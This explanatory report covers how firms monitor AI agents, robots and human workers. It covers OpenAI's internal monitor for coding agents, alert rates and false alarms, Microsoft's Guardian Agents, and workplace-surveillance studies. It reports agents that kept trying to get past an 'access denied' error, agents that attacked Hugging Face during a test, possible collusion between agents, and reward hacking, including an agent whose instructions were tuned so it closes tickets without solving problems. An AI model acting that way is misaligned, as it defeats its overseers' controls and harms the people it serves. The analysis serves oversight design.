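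Unitree also said it had completed most of its fixes for the reported security and network problems, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Pandaily mentions that the company promised to improve permission management, but doesn't mention any plan to stop the status reports. In July 2026 Unitree began fixing a flaw in how its cloud service checked who owned a robot, and it later paid $5,000 to the researcher who had reported this and related flaws, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026). That repair makes it harder to take over a robot but does not change what the robot sends to Unitree.

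Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, so he has a commercial interest in alarming findings. CIIRC notes that the public evidence comes mainly from the two 2025 papers and that nobody has repeated the work at scale. Humanoid Guide reports that no independent audit has settled the dispute.

The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), a notice from the US agency that authorises radio equipment, generally bars approval of new foreign-made models of advanced robots, partly because of the data they collect. The rule depends on where a robot is made and doesn't name Unitree. The FCC says models it has already approved are still legal to import and use.

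### What Boston Dynamics says it collects

According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, updated on 15 January 2026, the company's robot dog Spot automatically sends performance metrics whenever it is online. These include its serial number, how far it has walked, how often it has fallen, its collisions and some general information about its maps, but not images, sound or detailed scans. Owners can read the metrics, and owners of the Enterprise version can switch them off, but owners of the Explorer version cannot.

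Service logs from Boston Dynamics' Spot robot contain raw sensor data, and may include pictures and sound unless the owner has disabled image logging. The owner can send them to the company automatically, one at a time, or not at all. Boston Dynamics deletes them six months after upload unless it still needs them for repairs or improvements. Only the company can read the logs, because they reveal how Spot works internally, so owners can't check exactly what they are sending.

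Orbit, the company's fleet software, can also store inspection videos, site maps and its users' names and permissions in the cloud. Boston Dynamics says it looks at this data only with the customer's permission and deletes it within ten days after the account closes.

The notice gives a buyer far more information than Unitree's brief reply, but it is a company's description of its own product, while the G1 findings come from an outsider's measurements. A fair comparison would require someone to capture Spot's traffic too.

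The distributor could do that with its own robots. CIIRC recommends recording a robot's network traffic when it first starts up, and *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) advises switching off cloud features that the work doesn't require and reviewing the remaining outbound traffic. If the traffic is encrypted, staff can still see its destination and volume. An eavesdropper can see the same things, and *SoK* cites researchers who reconstructed what industrial robots were doing from the timing and size of encrypted messages.

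A check of the warehouse Wi-Fi may also miss data that a robot sends by another route. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a study of consumer robots, found more than 8.4 gigabytes of logs, maps and camera images stored on a robot lawnmower. One of the lawnmower's data channels bypassed the owner's Wi-Fi, and no documented setting turned it off. Before the distributor buys another robot, it should ask whether the machine has its own mobile connection.

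## Reviewing the records and acting on alerts

The distributor's traces and logs can prevent harm only if a program or a person reads them and somebody acts on what they contain. This work has five steps: automated screening, severity grading, human review, response and correction.

Suppose CS-014 answers a complaint about late syringes and mistakenly includes another clinic's name and order dates in the letter it emails. A screening program compares the letter with the ticket, finds the other clinic's name and raises an alert, which it grades as serious because a sent email can't be taken back. A reviewer opens the trace, confirms the mistake and stops CS-014 from sending letters, though the agent can still read tickets. Staff tell both clinics what happened. The next day Ruth Callan, the agent's owner, finds that the name came from a note saved in the wrong folder. She deletes the note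 and sets the mail system to hold any letter that names a customer other than the recipient.

Severity grading determines what the reviewer reads first. The grade can reflect how much harm an action could do, whether it can be reversed and whether it is still going on. A misspelt product name, for example, can wait. Correcting a faulty note is easy to skip once the immediate trouble is over, but it also protects other agents that may have read it.

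### What OpenAI's monitor found

OpenAI gave a rare account of such a system in March 2026, describing how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. The monitor covers all but 0.1% of the agents' traffic, as Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the whole conversation, including the agent's tool calls and reasoning. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it assigns a category and a severity grade, and people see only the sessions that look problematic.

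In five months the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 produced alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour. That is six or seven alerts a day, few enough for people to read each one properly. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as an agent coherently scheming against its users.

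In one of these cases, an agent met an "access denied" error and kept trying to get round it before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but didn't stop.

The figures don't include whatever the monitor missed. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure that on real traffic, and the distributor would have the same difficulty. If the distributor's screening catches four of the five bad tasks each day, the fifth is among about 49,500 tasks that raised no alert. A reviewer who read 500 of those every day would expect to find about one missed failure every 100 days.

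An employer can instead plant faulty tasks and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 80 out of 100, its true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 72% and 88%. But this method tests only for faults that somebody thought of. OpenAI's monitor got a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, though the company concedes that the test was easier than real use in several ways. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but that is a fairly weak test, since employees report only what they happen to notice.

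OpenAI produced all of these numbers itself and published them without an outside check. Its disclosures later in 2026 also make the clean record less reassuring. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. The attack doesn't contradict the March figures, which cover ordinary coding work, because the agents were taking part in a hacking test. But it does mean that five quiet months with one set of models and tasks are a poor guide to how newer models will behave on different tasks.

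OpenAI's staff had already found the agents' message board in June and let the test continue, so a more sensitive monitor wouldn't have helped much with the warnings the company missed before that attack.

### 504 alerts and four real cases

The earlier estimate of what checking is worth to the distributor left out the people who read the alerts. Of 50,000 daily tasks, five go wrong and the automated check catches four. Suppose the check also flags 1% of harmless tasks (its false alarm rate). That adds about 500 alerts a day, for a total of about 504.

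The share of alerts that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of tasks that go wrong, d is the share of those that the check catches, and f is the false alarm rate. With p at 0.0001, d at 0.8 and f at 0.01, the result is 0.8%, or one alert in 126. A check that is right about 99% of harmless tasks still produces mostly false alarms, because harmless tasks outnumber bad ones by almost 10,000 to one.

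If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, 504 alerts take 84 hours, more than a full day's work for ten people. At $50 an hour, that costs $4,200 and reduces the firm's daily gain from checking everything from $5,500 to $1,300. At a false alarm rate of about 1.3%, the gain disappears.

| Arrangement | Alerts a day | Hours of review | Daily gain after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every task, 1% false alarms | 504 | 84 | $1,300 |
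| Check every task, 0.1% false alarms | 54 | 9 | $5,050 |
| Check every task at 1%, then recheck the alerts | 54 | 9 | About $4,800 |
| Check only the riskiest tenth, 1% false alarms | 54 | 9 | About $6,500 |

The third row assumes that a more thorough program rereads each alert at a cost of 50 cents, dismisses nine in ten false alerts and keeps all the real ones. Anthropic's reviews keep a much smaller share, about one flagged transcript in 2,000. The fourth row does best because it avoids raising most of the false alarms, but this again depends on the firm knowing which tasks are risky.

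Firms can often lower the false alarm rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but then it misses more bad tasks. If lowering the rate to 0.1% meant catching three bad tasks a day instead of four, the distributor would still gain about $3,060, more than twice as much as in the first row, but the clinic affected by the extra missed case would be worse off.

All of this depends on someone reaching the real alerts in time. One reviewer can check 48 alerts in an eight-hour day. If she took them in random order from a queue of 504, she would find a real one about every two and a half days, and by then it might be too late to stop the parcel. Her attention would probably suffer too, because there are 125 false alarms for each real case.

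Network security teams have worked under these conditions for years. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many false, that they routinely miss critical ones, and that 71% of security operations centre staff experience burnout. They add that reviewing what agents do takes knowledge of the work. At a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, the reviewer has to judge whether a rejected application was a defensible decision or discrimination. That could easily take more than ten minutes. At 20 minutes an alert, the distributor would lose $2,900 a day if it checked every alert.

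### AI agents as reviewers

Microsoft proposes to have other AI agents do much of this reviewing. Its Guardian Agents, announced in October 2026, investigate why an agent has become riskier, examine the evidence, and recommend or apply restrictions, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026). They use a risk score that combines the monitored agent's activity with signals from sign-ins, data, devices and networks. The score changes as that agent works. People still set the objectives and make the consequential decisions.

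Microsoft would have people write the policies and approval conditions and leave the continuous monitoring to software, as Mynavi News explains. The main reason is that a company with thousands, or hundreds of thousands, of agents can't have its security staff examine every alert. Speed also matters, because an agent can do a great deal of damage before a person responds to an alert.

Some of these products are already on sale. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* reports that Microsoft made two agents generally available in November 2026, one that sorts alerts and one that investigates attacks, and that customers must approve high-impact actions. The evidence that these products work well is thin. A 2025 Computer Weekly article, *Microsoft unveils AI agents to automate security operations*, gives Microsoft's own results for an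 agent that sorts reports of fraudulent emails. Analysts who used it found malicious emails 6.5 times as fast, and their accuracy improved by "up to 77%". The results don't include how many malicious emails the agent dismissed. There are also many past examples of fraudulent email, whereas a reviewer of agents has to recognise mistakes that nobody has seen before.

A more basic objection is that an AI reviewer may have the same faults as the agent it reviews. Microsoft's security chief, Hayete Gallot, wrote that frontier models, the most advanced ones, "cannot be trusted" and that agents will "collude with other agents", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. If she is right, this also applies to any reviewer that runs on a frontier model.

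The problem can arise without collusion. Suppose half of the distributor's failures happen because the model misreads a certain kind of order form, and the reviewer runs on the same model. The reviewer might catch only 10% of those failures and 80% of the others, or 45% overall. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the firm's daily gain would fall from $5,050 to about $1,565. The alerts would look the same as before, so nobody would notice unless they had planted some misread forms as tests.

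Nadim Abdo, who runs Microsoft's identity and network access business, wrote that the final controls "must sit outside the model", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*. Under Microsoft's approach, a Guardian Agent may conclude that an agent is misbehaving, but ordinary software with fixed rules enforces the restriction. This limits what a faulty or hijacked agent can do, but it doesn't help if the Guardian Agent never notices the problem.

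The distributor could run the reviewer on a different vendor's model, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. It could also give the reviewer evidence that CS-014 didn't write, such as the accounts system's own list of credits. A simple comparison of branch addresses, without any model, would have caught the Harbour Dental error. The firm should let an AI reviewer tighten another agent's permissions but never loosen them. An attacker who took over the reviewer could still halt the work, but couldn't open the customer file.

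### Scores and what they leave out

Employers also combine records into performance scores, and a score can change the work it measures. The economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explained how in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In a simple version of their model, a worker divides her effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. She is paid

s + a₁t₁ + a₂t₂

where s is a fixed wage and a₁ and a₂ are what she earns for an extra unit of effort on each task. Her effort costs her C(t₁ + t₂), so both tasks are equally tiring.

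If she moves one unit of effort from the second task to the first, her total effort stays the same and her pay changes by a₁ − a₂, so she will put all her effort into whichever task pays more. When the employer can't measure the second task, a₂ is zero, and even a small bonus on the first leads her to neglect the second entirely. A fixed wage may work better, since workers in the model do some work without a bonus and then have no reason to neglect either task. Holmström and Milgrom applied the argument to proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

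Real workers don't switch so completely, but a warehouse quota has a similar effect. Suppose the distributor expects its pickers to collect 100 items an hour, and one of them finds a crushed box of gloves. Reporting it takes two minutes, in which she could pick about three items, and the scanner counts a crushed box the same as a sound one. If she is behind for the day, she may well send the box to the dental clinic, which will then complain.

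An agent has no effort to save, so that mechanism doesn't apply to it. Its work can still shift toward whatever raises its score, because people use scores to choose between versions. Suppose the owner of CS-014 tries two sets of instructions. With the old set, the agent closes 92% of its 250 daily tickets at the first reply and solves the customer's problem in 88%. The new set tells the agent to sound more final, so fewer customers write back. The agent then closes 96% and solves 80%. An owner who looks only at closed tickets will choose the new instructions, and each day the firm will close 10 more tickets but solve 20 fewer problems.

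Training can do the same thing on a much larger scale. Engineers call it reward hacking when a model learns to get a high score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Gallot cites it as one reason not to trust frontier models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were largely looking for a way to pass their test.

If the distributor drops the quota, the picker can go back to reporting damage the same afternoon, because she already knew that clinics don't want crushed gloves. But dropping an agent's score doesn't change a model that the vendor has already trained on it, or instructions that someone has already rewritten. The firm has to change the model or the instructions. It should also measure success in a way that the people who tune the agent can't easily tune for, such as by phoning 20 randomly chosen customers a week to ask whether the credit arrived.

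Alert counts can also become a score of this kind. If the distributor judges owners by how few alerts their agents raise, an owner can improve her figures by fixing the agent or, more quickly, by making the monitor less sensitive. Someone other than the owner should therefore control the monitor's settings.

### From narrower access to retirement

Once a reviewer has confirmed a problem, the firm has to decide how far to restrict the agent. Microsoft's new controls can let an agent read but not write, reduce its access to data and networks, require a person's approval or, at the highest levels of risk, isolate or stop it. In an example from Help Net Security, an agent that processes expense claims encounters suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated to its job. The system removes its power to approve claims but still lets it review them.

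For CS-014 the options might look like this, from the mildest to the most severe, with the repair of past work at the end.

| Response | When to use it | What continues | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow its access | A letter mentions another customer | The agent reads tickets and drafts replies for staff to send | The fault may also affect the work it still does |
| Require approval | Several credits go to the wrong branch | Everything, more slowly | Busy supervisors approve without reading |
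| Suspend it | It repeatedly attempts actions outside its job and nobody knows why | Staff handle its tickets | Other agents with the same fault keep running |
| Retire it | The fault comes back after two corrections | A replacement takes over | Old keys and notes stay behind |
| Undo its work | It has already changed orders or accounts | Unaffected work | Later tasks may depend on the wrong result |

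Staff can also undo what the agent did, alongside any of the other responses. To reverse the £54 credit to Harbour Dental's Mill Lane branch, they have to take it back, credit Station Road, check whether Mill Lane has already spent it on another order, and look for any note the agent saved about it. If a letter has already gone out, they can only send another one.

The severity of an automatic response should depend partly on the false alarm rate. With 504 alerts a day across 200 agents, each agent raises about 2.5. If every alert suspended the agent and a reviewer took four hours to clear it, the average agent would be suspended for ten hours a day, almost always because of false alarms. Holding only the flagged credit or letter for four hours would be much less disruptive. Full suspension makes sense for rare alerts where even a short delay in stopping the agent could cause serious harm.

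Suspending an agent gives a firm time to find out what went wrong, and the suspension can be temporary. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had suspended a model built for long tasks and then brought it back under monitoring. Before bringing an agent back, a firm has to decide what would prove that the problem is fixed. The distributor could replay the failed task with corrected instructions, let CS-014 draft replies without sending them, and then let it issue credits again, with each one requiring approval.

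A short trial is weak evidence that an agent rarely fails. By a statistical rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in n tasks, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. After four days and 1,000 clean tasks, the distributor could say only that CS-014 probably fails less than about three times in 1,000. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean tasks, or 120 days. A monitored return can reveal a common fault that the repair missed, but the firm will have to keep watching for rare ones long after the agent is back at work.

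### Where a robot should stop

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping partway through a physical action can create dangers of its own. A robot that loses its permissions halfway through a task may be holding a loaded shelf off the ground, whereas an AI agent leaves an open ticket. The people who run a robot should therefore decide in advance what state it must reach when somebody withdraws its authorisation.

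The right state depends on what the robot is doing. If R-27 is empty, it can stop where it is, unless it is blocking a fire exit. If it has half lifted a shelf, it should lower the shelf before stopping. If it is carrying a shelf down an aisle, it could drive slowly to the nearest marked bay, but it must still brake at once if somebody steps in front of it.

A robot's authorisation may be withdrawn even when the robot has no fault and poses no hazard. R-27 could drive smoothly to the loading bay, avoiding everybody, on a job that an intruder had given it. Gill-Lakhowal notes that an action can be safe and still be unauthorised. The robot's collision sensors won't detect that a job is unauthorised, so the order to stop has to come from the system that controls its permissions.

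Many factories already have part of the answer. Gill-Lakhowal mentions two industrial standards, PackML, which defines the states a packaging machine can be in, and ISA-88, which covers batch production. Valves and brakes also return to fixed positions when power fails. But the engineers who chose these states and positions may have been planning for breakdowns, so somebody needs to check that they also suit a robot that is working normally.

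The order takes time to reach the wheels. If R-27 travels at 1.5 metres a second and the message takes two seconds to arrive, the robot covers three metres before it begins to slow down. Gill-Lakhowal recommends documenting this delay and who approved the exit plan, then testing the plan by withdrawing authorisation at random moments and comparing what the robot does with what it should do. If R-27 ended up in the right state in all 200 tests, its failure rate would be below about 1.5% by the same rule of thumb. That is good enough for a robot that might block an aisle, but perhaps not for one that lifts loads above people's heads.

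The standard for warehouse robots such as R-27 is ISO 3691-4:2023, which covers driverless industrial trucks, according to Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety*. Robots that have to keep their balance are harder to stop safely. Without power, a wheeled robot stands still but a two-legged one falls over, so its safe state might be sitting down. According to Robey, a researcher quoted in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, shutting down at preset limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most of the risks, but robots that use AI models respond to many more kinds of input and need several layers of protection.

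One of those layers should work without the model. The Robot Report describes research in which a single manipulated image froze a robot's decision-making, and it stopped responding to instructions. A robot in that condition may be motionless, but it isn't in a planned safe state, because it could have frozen anywhere and won't respond to an order to move. R-27's stop command should go directly to the controller that drives its motors and lift.

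The distributor also has to choose how many robots to stop. Halting all 40 because of one strange reading could block the aisles when people need to get through. The Robot Report favours containing the affected part where possible. But if the fault might be in the fleet software, which gives every robot its jobs, stopping only R-27 could leave the cause in place.

### Two hours or three months

How much harm a failure does depends on how long it takes to notice it, to stop the cause, and to tell the people affected. Suppose that after the Harbour Dental mistake on 19 May, the Station Road branch phoned the next morning and staff moved the £54 within an hour. But the cause remained until 2 June, when Ruth Callan added a branch field to the approval request. For those two weeks, every supervisor was still approving credits without seeing the branch.

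Published timelines rarely separate the delay in detecting an incident from the delay in disclosing it. In March 2026, Meta's internal agent exposed user and company data for two hours before somebody caught it. That figure leaves out how long Meta took to inform anyone whose data was involved. An Australian case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, stretched from June to September 2026. The two periods don't measure the same thing, so comparing them doesn't show that Meta was quicker. A delay of months can come from slow detection or slow disclosure, and better screening would shorten only the first.

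OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report.

Similarly, the distributor might learn about its failures from a clinic. It should give customers a contact address that a person checks, and link every complaint about an agent's work to the trace. It also needs to decide beforehand who will tell customers about a failure and how soon. For the people whose details went to the wrong clinic, the delay in telling them may matter most, because they can't protect themselves until they know.

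### When the worker can answer

An employer would normally tell a clerk suspected of crediting the wrong branch what she was accused of, show her the evidence and hear her side before deciding anything. She might explain that Mill Lane handles the accounts for both branches. Ride-hailing drivers whose accounts were deactivated by software didn't get this chance, though some laws now restrict the practice.

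Hearing the worker's side is fair to somebody who could lose her income, and it helps the firm get the facts right, since she may know something that isn't in the log. Only the second reason applies to an agent like CS-014, which has no income to lose. The firm has to get the missing facts by replaying the task and asking the people who work alongside the agent.

False alarms make the difference between workers and agents much greater. If the distributor ran its 1% monitor over the same number of tasks done by clerks, with the same failure rate, and disciplined a clerk for every alert, 125 out of every 126 penalties would be for work with nothing wrong in it. Blocking one of CS-014's credits by mistake makes a clinic wait until the afternoon, whereas a clerk suspended by mistake loses wages and perhaps her reputation. The firm therefore needs much stronger evidence before it acts against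 a clerk.

An alert about an agent can also lead to an accusation against a person, such as the supervisor who approved the Harbour Dental credit. She should see the trace and have a chance to answer before anyone decides she was careless.

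## What monitoring does to human workers

The distributor monitors its staff as well as its machines. Handheld scanners count the items each picker collects in an hour, and the agents' traces show how long supervisors take to approve a credit. Employers usually keep such records hoping that people will work better if watched. Researchers who combine the available studies find no improvement in performance on average and a small rise in stress. But the effects vary widely between workplaces. Some restaurants sold more after their managers began looking for theft, while some factory lines produced more after a curtain hid them from view.

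### The average effects

In 2022, two research teams published meta-analyses of electronic monitoring, which combine the results of many separate studies and give more weight to the more precise ones. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitored people reported more stress whatever form the monitoring took.

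*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples, some of which had data on more than one outcome. It also covered misconduct, such as deliberately working slowly, wasting the firm's resources or humiliating a colleague.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval | Pairs in 100 where the monitored worker scores higher |
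|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 44 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 56 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 49 |
| Misconduct | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 55 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that two things are unrelated. The last column puts each correlation in everyday terms. If monitoring had nothing to do with stress and we paired monitored workers with unmonitored ones at random, the monitored worker would be the more stressed in 50 pairs out of 100. A correlation of 0.11 raises that to about 56, assuming groups of equal size and scores that follow a bell curve. Nobody would notice such a difference by walking round an office. Siegel and colleagues argue that it may still seriously harm people who are monitored for years, which is plausible, but short studies can't confirm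 it.

The effects also vary widely between studies. For stress, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.18, which is larger than the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, more monitoring would be associated with less stress in roughly a quarter of settings. On the same assumption, it would be associated with better performance in nearly half of settings and worse performance in the rest.

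Monitoring had a correlation of 0.16 with stress in studies of real workplaces and zero in laboratory studies. Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies underestimate the effect, because a student folding paper aeroplanes for a few minutes has no salary at stake. But almost all the workplace studies compared people or firms that may have differed in ways other than monitoring. An employer that monitors closely may also set tight quotas, which could account for some of the stress. Studies of misconduct have a similar problem, because a firm where people steal has more reason to install cameras.

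Of the 32 samples behind the performance figures, 24 came from laboratories. Many of the other studies were done in call centres, and half of all the studies were done by 2009, before most of today's tracking software existed. The result of almost exactly zero is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in the distributor's warehouse. The estimate has also changed with the choice of studies. In a preliminary version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), Ravid's team found a small gain in task performance, a correlation of 0.11, but they did not find that gain in the published analysis.

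A later review, König's *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (2024), reached much the same averages. It describes the overall effect on performance as neutral and suggests that opposite effects may be cancelling out. Suppose the distributor starts timing 100 pickers. Twenty who had been taking it easy now collect eight more items an hour, while the other 80 resent the timing and collect two fewer. The gain and the loss are both 160 items an hour, so the warehouse's total output stays the same even though every picker's output has changed.

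### Restaurant theft and hospital hand-washing

Restaurant servers can steal from their employers in several ways. For example, when a customer pays for a drink in cash, the server can move the drink to another table's bill and pocket the money. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 American restaurants from five chains that installed software to detect such theft. The software sent managers a weekly report naming the servers responsible for the most blatant cases.

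The study's main strength is that the date a restaurant received the software had little to do with how much theft it suffered, because the vendor's installation team visited restaurants according to its own travel schedule. The researchers could therefore compare changes at restaurants that had just received the software with changes at others over the same period.

The theft the software could identify fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%. Drink sales, the main source of theft and about half of a restaurant's profit, accounted for $927 of the increase. Most of the change came from servers who stayed in their jobs, each of whom stole a little less and sold about $2 more an hour. The team drew the same conclusion in the version published in 2015.

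A $24 fall in theft can't explain a $2,975 rise in revenue. The software reported only indefensible cases, so it may have stopped far more theft than it counted. Or servers who could no longer steal may have tried to earn the money back in tips by selling more and serving people better. Tips rose from 14.8% to 15.1% of the bill, which fits this second explanation. But that explanation depends on how restaurants pay. The distributor's pickers earn no tips, so catching one who steals gloves would give her no reason to pick faster.

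Servers with a history of theft were also more likely to leave. They rarely left within two weeks of appearing in a report, so managers seem to have seldom fired anyone. Pierce and colleagues think these servers left by choice because the job now paid less. Other servers worked an average of 2.25 more hours a week, perhaps because managers gave more shifts to people they trusted. The sales records can't show how any of the servers felt about the software.

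Hospitals have also used monitoring to improve hand hygiene, since fewer than half of caregivers reliably clean their hands before dealing with a patient. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) followed 71 units in 42 hospitals for three and a half years. Caregivers wore radio badges that recorded when they used a sanitiser dispenser. The units started monitoring at different times, which again let the researchers separate its effect from general trends.

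Dispenser use rose from 28.4 to 46 times per bed per day, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, while staff without badges didn't change their habits. Use kept rising until the twentieth month, then declined. After three years it was back to its first-month level, which was still well above the starting level. The researchers estimated that the decline would take ten years to erase the whole gain.

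Nine units stopped monitoring individuals but kept counting how often the dispensers ran, and hand hygiene there fell below its level before the badges were introduced. UCLA Anderson Review reports a drop from 35 uses a day before the programme to 28.4 afterwards. It also gives 28.4 as the starting figure for all the units, so one of these numbers may be a mistake, but Staats and colleagues also report a fall.

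The researchers suspect that three years of wearing the badges had replaced the caregivers' own reasons for cleaning their hands, leaving them less motivated when the badges stopped. But the nine units weren't a random selection, and their managers may have dropped the badges because they had lost interest in hygiene generally. Either way, an employer shouldn't assume that a short period of monitoring will create lasting good habits.

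Results also varied between hospitals. RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* reports that hand cleaning rose 180% at the most successful hospital and that, after one hospital removed the system, it fell 75.6% from its peak there. Units where colleagues already expected each other to clean their hands gained the most, so the units that most needed to improve benefited least.

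Cleaning one's hands is a single act that a sensor can recognise, and nobody on the ward opposes it in principle. Siegel and colleagues excluded hand-hygiene studies from their averages because most work has many more parts, so their result for performance leaves out one of the kinds of work where monitoring is most effective.

### Workers behind a curtain

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a huge mobile phone factory in southern China, where managers could see across the whole floor. He first placed students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers. Their new colleagues showed them quicker ways to do the job, then went back to the official method whenever a manager came near. Workers found it easier to hide their improvements than to explain them to a manager, which took time and might lead to trouble.

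Bernstein then had curtains hung around a few randomly chosen lines. Output on those lines rose by 10% to 15% compared with the rest. The workers could now experiment, swap tasks and solve small problems without having to act differently in front of visitors. Managers could no longer see how they worked, but the factory still counted what each line produced.

This is unusually good evidence because the experiment assigned the curtains to lines at random. But only a few lines got them, all in one factory. Each curtain surrounded a whole team, whose members could still see one another, and it may have made them feel more like a team. The experiment supports giving a group some privacy in how it works while checking its output, which is different from leaving each person unsupervised.

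### Control, responsibility and speeding trucks

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) used a laboratory game to isolate what an employer may lose by showing distrust. They paired students in Zurich as boss and worker. The worker started with 120 points and decided how many to give the boss, who received double that number. Before the worker decided, the boss could set a minimum or leave the decision open.

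When the boss could require a minimum of 10 points, workers gave an average of 23 if the boss left the amount up to them and 17.5 if the boss imposed the minimum. Some workers who would have been generous cut back to roughly what the rule required. When the minimum was 20, the averages were about the same, roughly 27 points without the requirement and 25 with it. The higher minimum forced the least generous workers to give more, which roughly offset what the others held back.

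*Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated the versions with low and medium minimums using 476 students. Some workers again gave less under control, but the loss was usually too small to make control a bad choice. The reaction to distrust seems real, though not reliably large. The game is also only a partial model of monitoring, since a minimum limits what the worker can do but gives the boss no information about the worker's behavior.

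Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Stripped of Agency* that monitoring may also weaken people's sense of responsibility for their own conduct. They surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions or damage property. The survey couldn't establish whether the monitoring or the misconduct came first. In a second study, they gave about 200 people a set of tasks and told half that they were under electronic surveillance. Those people cheated more than the others when they had the chance.

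That result seems to contradict the one from the restaurants, possibly because the two kinds of monitoring were different. A server knew that if she moved a drink to the wrong bill, her manager would receive a report naming her. Someone who knows only that she is being monitored can't tell whether a particular act would be caught, and may feel that policing her behaviour is now her employer's job. This explanation is speculative, because nobody has compared the two arrangements directly. Siegel and colleagues' analysis of misconduct includes work by Thiel's team, so its average doesn't independently confirm the finding.

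Monitoring truck drivers achieved its immediate aim but may have made something else worse. American rules limit most long-distance drivers to 11 hours of driving between rests. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made it easy to underreport them. From December 2017, the government required most of them to use electronic devices that connect to the engine and record driving time automatically.

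Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, examined roadside inspections and accidents before and after the United States began requiring electronic devices that log truckers' driving hours. Most large trucking companies already used the devices, so the researchers could compare them with small firms that had to start. Violations of the limits on driving hours fell, but accidents did not. At small firms, inspectors recorded more unsafe driving, such as speeding.

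The likely reason is that drivers under pressure can meet the 11-hour driving limit in ways that cancel its safety benefit. A 690-mile trip takes eleven and a half hours at 60 miles an hour. With a paper log, a driver could finish the trip and leave out the extra half hour. With an electronic log, she has to average nearly 63 miles an hour or stop for the night thirty miles short. The electronic log records only hours, which are an indirect measure of tiredness.

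### When software does the watching

Most of this research compares monitoring with no monitoring, but the distributor often has to choose between a supervisor and a program. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) compared the two in four experiments. In the first, 107 people recalled times when a person or an algorithm had monitored them. In the next two, 157 and 117 people thought up ideas while either a human or an AI system supposedly evaluated them. In the last, 814 people imagined working in a call centre.

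People under algorithmic surveillance felt they had less autonomy in three of the four experiments, and criticised the surveillance more in the first three. They also performed worse in both idea-generating tasks. In the first and last experiments, they said they were more likely to resist, for example by leaving. Participants in the imagined call centre objected less if they learned that the algorithm would help them improve rather than judge them.

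One reason may be that a supervisor can take circumstances into account. If a picker falls behind because R-27, one of the distributor's robots, has blocked an aisle, the shift lead can see why, but a program that only counts scans will record a slow hour. The experiments lasted minutes, though, and people who intend to leave an imagined job may put up with a real one for years. Such experiments may also miss an advantage of software, which can apply the same standard to everyone, including a picker whose shift lead dislikes her.

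*It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2024) draws on interviews with workers from a range of industries and on posts on the discussion site Reddit, where workers described long experience of being monitored. Workers worried about their health, safety and privacy, and often couldn't find out what their employer was recording. Some shared complaints and advice with other workers, and others used technical tricks to defeat the monitoring software.

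A popular trick among office workers is to use a cheap device that keeps the mouse moving so that the computer appears to be in use. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity. If a firm treats mouse movement as work, some employees will fake the movement, and the firm may then buy more software to detect this.

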